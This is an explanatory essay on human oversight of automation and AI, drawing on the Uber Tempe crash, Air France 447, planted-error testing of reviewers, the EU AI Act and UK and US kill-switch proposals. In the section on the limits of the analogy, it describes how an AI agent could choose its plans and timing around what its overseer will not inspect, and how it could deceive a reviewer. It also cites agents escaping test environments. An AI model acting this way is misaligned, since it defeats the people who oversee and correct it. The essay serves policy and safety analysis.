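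In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber worried that false alarms would cause hard braking, the software then delayed braking for a second without alerting the operator. Its first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

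An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. The operator could take over at any moment by braking or steering, and an unnecessary stop would have caused almost no trouble. But she was streaming a video on her phone, had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and looked up only one second before the crash.

The NTSB listed the Uber operator's distraction first among the causes, but also called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system because it rarely fails. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cameras that faced the operators. Having an operator in the car made it easier to do without other safeguards, including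 automatic ones that don't depend on a person's attention.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and left the factory-fitted braking system switched on. It also installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Air France flight 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its speed readings, probably because ice crystals had blocked the sensors. The autopilot disconnected and left two co-pilots flying by hand at 35,000 feet, with the captain out of the cockpit. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

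The French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) shows how little of that time was useful. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Within 46 seconds a continuous warning sounded for a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the pilots saw a rapid series of messages about the consequences and none about the disagreement itself.

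The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall was getting worse, because the computers rejected the sensor data once the measured speed was low enough. When the pilot finally, and correctly, lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A safety signal that stops in the worst conditions can therefore discourage operators from responding correctly.

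The pilots had full authority over the aircraft, but they had no proposal to refuse and could not stop in mid-air. They had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, and they had practised stalls in a simulator at low altitude, when they expected the stall warning. The BEA didn't treat them as unusually bad pilots, because crews in similar earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss the warning as false.

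### Comparing the conditions

| Case | Time available | Information shown | Authority held | Cost of saying no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | About 15 minutes before radar could settle it | Five launches, with nothing on radar | Judging the alarm real or false | Lost warning time if wrong; an investigation |
| Patriot | Too little for direct control of a missile engagement | An aircraft labelled as a missile, then a false missile track | Holding fire or aborting a missile in flight | Possible death if the threat was real |
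| Uber | 2 to 4 seconds | The road ahead; no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Braking or steering at any time | A needless stop |
| Air France 447 | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | False speeds and many messages, none naming the fault | Full manual control | Nothing to refuse |

Lack of formal authority doesn't explain any of the three failures. The consequences of refusing don't explain all three either, since they were mildest in the Uber car. Petrov had more time than the others, and he had reasons for doubt that were independent of the system he was checking. Four famous cases aren't enough to establish which of these differences mattered most and, as with the AI incidents, we can't use them to estimate how often people succeed.

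### Testing airport screeners

Airports insert images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds, a practice called threat image projection. This lets airports measure how often screeners catch the fake weapons during ordinary work, and it gives screeners regular practice at finding something they might otherwise almost never see. AI companies mostly lack both this kind of measurement and this kind of practice for the people who review their agents.

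Suppose a reviewer checks 200 agent actions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The reviewer will see a dangerous action about once every 50 working days. If the company tests the reviewer by making every hundredth action a harmless imitation of a dangerous one, the reviewer will see two imitations a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that records of test results are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against staff.

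Bainbridge opposed a similar idea, artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. She cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Airports avoid this problem because a fake weapon looks like a passenger's crime rather than a fault in the X-ray machine, whereas a planted error in an agent's work looks like the agent's failure. A company could reduce the loss of trust by telling reviewers immediately afterwards which errors were planted. Some loss of trust may also be healthy if reviewers approve too much.

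### How far the analogy holds

None of these older machines had any model of the person supervising it. The clouds over Montana would have caused the same false alarm whoever was on duty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that an AI agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations and timing accordingly. If a reviewer looks closely at a fifth of an agent's actions, a random fault has a 20% chance of being among them, but an agent that knows which actions will be checked can bring that chance close to zero. Petrov's reasoning would also be much weaker against a system trying to deceive him, because a system that knew he expected a real attack to be massive would report hundreds of missiles.

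Most of the older failures were also of a known kind. Air France had begun replacing the speed sensors on its fleet two days before the accident, and drivers know that people sometimes cross roads away from crossings. Trainers can rehearse failures like these, but Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need to practise general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Planted errors have the same limitation, since a company can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of.

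Engineers could also learn from each accident. The Soviet Union added a satellite that saw the American missile fields from a different angle, and the BEA made 41 safety recommendations after flight 447. Even in aviation this process can be too slow. Crews had repeatedly failed to follow the procedure for lost speed readings before that flight, and nobody had fixed the problem. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that loss of control over AI may be irreversible. Companies can still learn from incidents they manage to contain, but they can't count on learning from a severe one in time.

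The lessons about people apply much better to advanced AI, because boredom and lack of practice don't depend on the machine's goals. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and found a similar pattern with AI agents. As agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

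Independent evidence, like Petrov's radar, is probably even more valuable with AI. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) observes that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain its assessment is correct. An overseer who can't follow the reasoning can still check the conclusion against a source the AI doesn't control.

Bainbridge's advice about speed also applies to AI. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If a failure develops within seconds, people can't be the safeguard, and designers need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that if they can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

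## Legal requirements for human oversight

Lawmakers tend to allow a risky AI system as long as a person oversees it, which is a milder position than Bainbridge took on dangerous industrial processes. Some laws now list what the overseer must be able to do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known list is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to do five things. For software that ranks job applicants, they would mean roughly this:

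| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in hiring |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot anomalies | The recruiter knows that the software handles foreign degrees badly |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter remembers that a high score can make a weak application look strong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of doing well in the job |
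| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can interview someone the software rejected |
| Stop the system safely | The recruiter can halt the screening without losing any applications |

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these rules cover much of the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. But Article 14 sets no limit on workload, and knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment on this bias in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.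 Experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

The Act also has no measure of whether oversight works. Providers must declare a high-risk system's accuracy, but nobody has to declare what share of its errors the overseer catches. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody explains how companies should comply or who the overseer should be. The most concrete requirement covers software that identifies people remotely, such as from their faces. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person adds less protection if both tend to make the same mistakes, and they may because they see the same match.

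In June, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which were due to start in August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### How far the Act covers loss of control

Article 14 mainly addresses errors in particular uses. It applies to high-risk systems, which are those that are part of certain regulated products or intended for use in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents fall under the Act without necessarily being high-risk. They describe an agent that lost over $1,000 running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Article 14 wouldn't apply to that agent, but it would apply if an employer used the same model to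 screen job applicants. It also wouldn't normally apply to a research agent that trains its own successor, although such an agent could do far more damage than either of the others.

The Act separately requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties and includes loss of control among the risks it covers. The duties don't include appointing a human overseer who can stop the model.

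The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a test in which agents unexpectedly reached the live internet.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act may be a poor fit for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes an AI system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Neither assumption holds for an agent that picks up new tools and tasks as it works, so an overseer's training on the system's limits may be out of date within months.

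### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green's 2022 paper on government algorithms is the main critique of laws like Article 14. Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight. Some restrict decisions made entirely by software, some require that officials remain free to depart from the software's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input.

He objects that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice and overrule good advice. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed software. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and then use the score more widely than it otherwise could. Similarly, a deployer may let an AI agent do more because a reviewer is present.

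Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, and get public approval before adopting it. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the officials.

Later experiments on reviewers mostly support his first objection. But Green compared the text of policies with experiments done elsewhere, and didn't measure how officials performed under any of the 41 policies. So his survey gives good reason to demand evidence before relying on an overseer, but weaker reason to think that no oversight policy could work.

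Evidence about how such rules work in practice is scarce. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal directory Chambers, the ICO found that many employers were probably relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement and didn't realise it. The ICO says British law allows such decisions if employers apply certain safeguards, but an employer who doesn't know that a decision is automated is unlikely to apply them. The inquiry was small and didn't measure how many errors people caught, but it suggests that some oversight fails because nobody is really reviewing the decisions, rather than because reviewers miss errors.

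### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described another danger of putting a person next to a machine. The nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and so shield the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447.

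In a more recent case, the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, even though it had removed safeguards. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly to blame because she was watching a video, but a company that expects the operator to take the blame has less reason to fix its own part of the problem.

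Blame can also make oversight worse. The EDPS warns that operators may fail to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. Operators can blame the system for a mistake if they followed it, but not if they overruled it. A law that holds overseers responsible for results without protecting them when they refuse to approve a decision could therefore encourage them to approve more.

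The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks.

### The case for legal duties

These objections are strongest against laws that require only a human overseer. A law can also give the overseer power they wouldn't otherwise have. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator had an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the algorithm was used. A legal right to suspend the algorithm would have given its members some influence, regardless of how well they could concentrate.

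The law can also make companies prove that their oversight is real. Colorado adopted rules in November 2026 for automated decisions such as hiring, under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney (2026) explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that if software scores an applicant and the employer looks at the score before or while deciding, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision. An employer who disputes this needs evidence about the person who decided, such as what else they looked at, how long they had and whether they could disagree with the software. The burden of proof therefore falls on the employer, who has the records. But an employer could document that a recruiter spent 20 minutes reading and had full authority to disagree, even if that recruiter always follows the score, so the state should also ask how often reviewers catch errors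 planted to test them.

Finally, a law can give companies a reason to build the ability to stop a system before they need it. A company that spends money on this when its rivals don't may fall behind, but requiring it of every company in a country removes much of that disadvantage among them. Regulators can also check for a working shutdown mechanism much more easily than they can check whether a reviewer is paying attention. The case for legally requiring powers and technical capabilities is therefore stronger than the case for requiring vigilance.

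### British proposals

In a report published in September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed an AI law with stricter rules for riskier systems. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the law would let an independent regulator take AI systems off the market and would require advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It would also ban the development of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including through the ability to evade human control. This ban is closer to Bainbridge's conclusion than Article 14 is.

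The committee also set a standard for individual reviewers. As Crick (2026) summarises it in *Human rights in the loop*, a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. The committee's standard is good but would be hard to enforce by asking reviewers whether they meet it, because they may not notice the system's influence, as the experiment with data analysts showed.

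The committee wants developers of the most capable models to submit them to the AI Security Institute for evaluation. Developers currently cooperate with the institute voluntarily, as the committee notes in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Mandatory evaluation would test the model, but not necessarily the people who oversee it. All of these are recommendations, which the government can reject.

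In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". Britain hopes to conclude it in 2027, during its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

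The first guardrail combines alignment with oversight, so it depends on solving a problem that the agreement can't solve. The AI Security Institute has said there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The proposal doesn't yet give anyone a legal power. Its effectiveness would depend mainly on the independent checks, and their value depends on what the experts may see and whether they can delay a release. The institute plans to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting.

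### Shutdown powers in the United States

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House in July 2026. In its current form, the bill would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their AI systems. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

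Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. For the smallest of them, each day of defiance could cost about two weeks of that revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year from the technology, it could cost about 15% of one day's revenue.

After a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the government must verify this by an audit, inspection or similar means. The bill doesn't require a drill beforehand, so the first full test of a shutdown mechanism could be a real emergency. Regulators could fix this by making each company shut down a running model once a year while inspectors time it.

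The definitions also leave gaps. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, even if people can easily stop it. This definition is very broad, but the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the intrusion into Hugging Face as a reason for the bill. But OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies. The bill might also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, because it applies to technology that companies make available to others. The Secretary would update the definitions every year and could close some of these gaps.

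Speed is another limit. The intrusion into Hugging Face escalated within hours, while the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. The company's own staff or software would therefore have to make the quick decisions, and the government's order would be a backstop if the company refused to act. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified. This bill is fairly clear about who decides, but leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion over the other two.

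The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would intervene earlier. According to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, which should give them a stronger reason to check whether their overseers catch such actions. The evaluators could continuously test whether oversight works, but most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

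### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI company might similarly require that people decide whether to release a new model. The two presidents' joint position leaves the nuclear decision with the national leaders who already had it. It isn't a treaty, and it includes no inspections or other way to check that either country complies.

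The statement is still valuable because both governments would find it harder to justify handing that decision to a machine. But it doesn't stop either country from using AI in the warning systems leaders use to judge whether an attack has begun. Petrov's job was to assess such warnings, and a country could automate that job without breaking the commitment.
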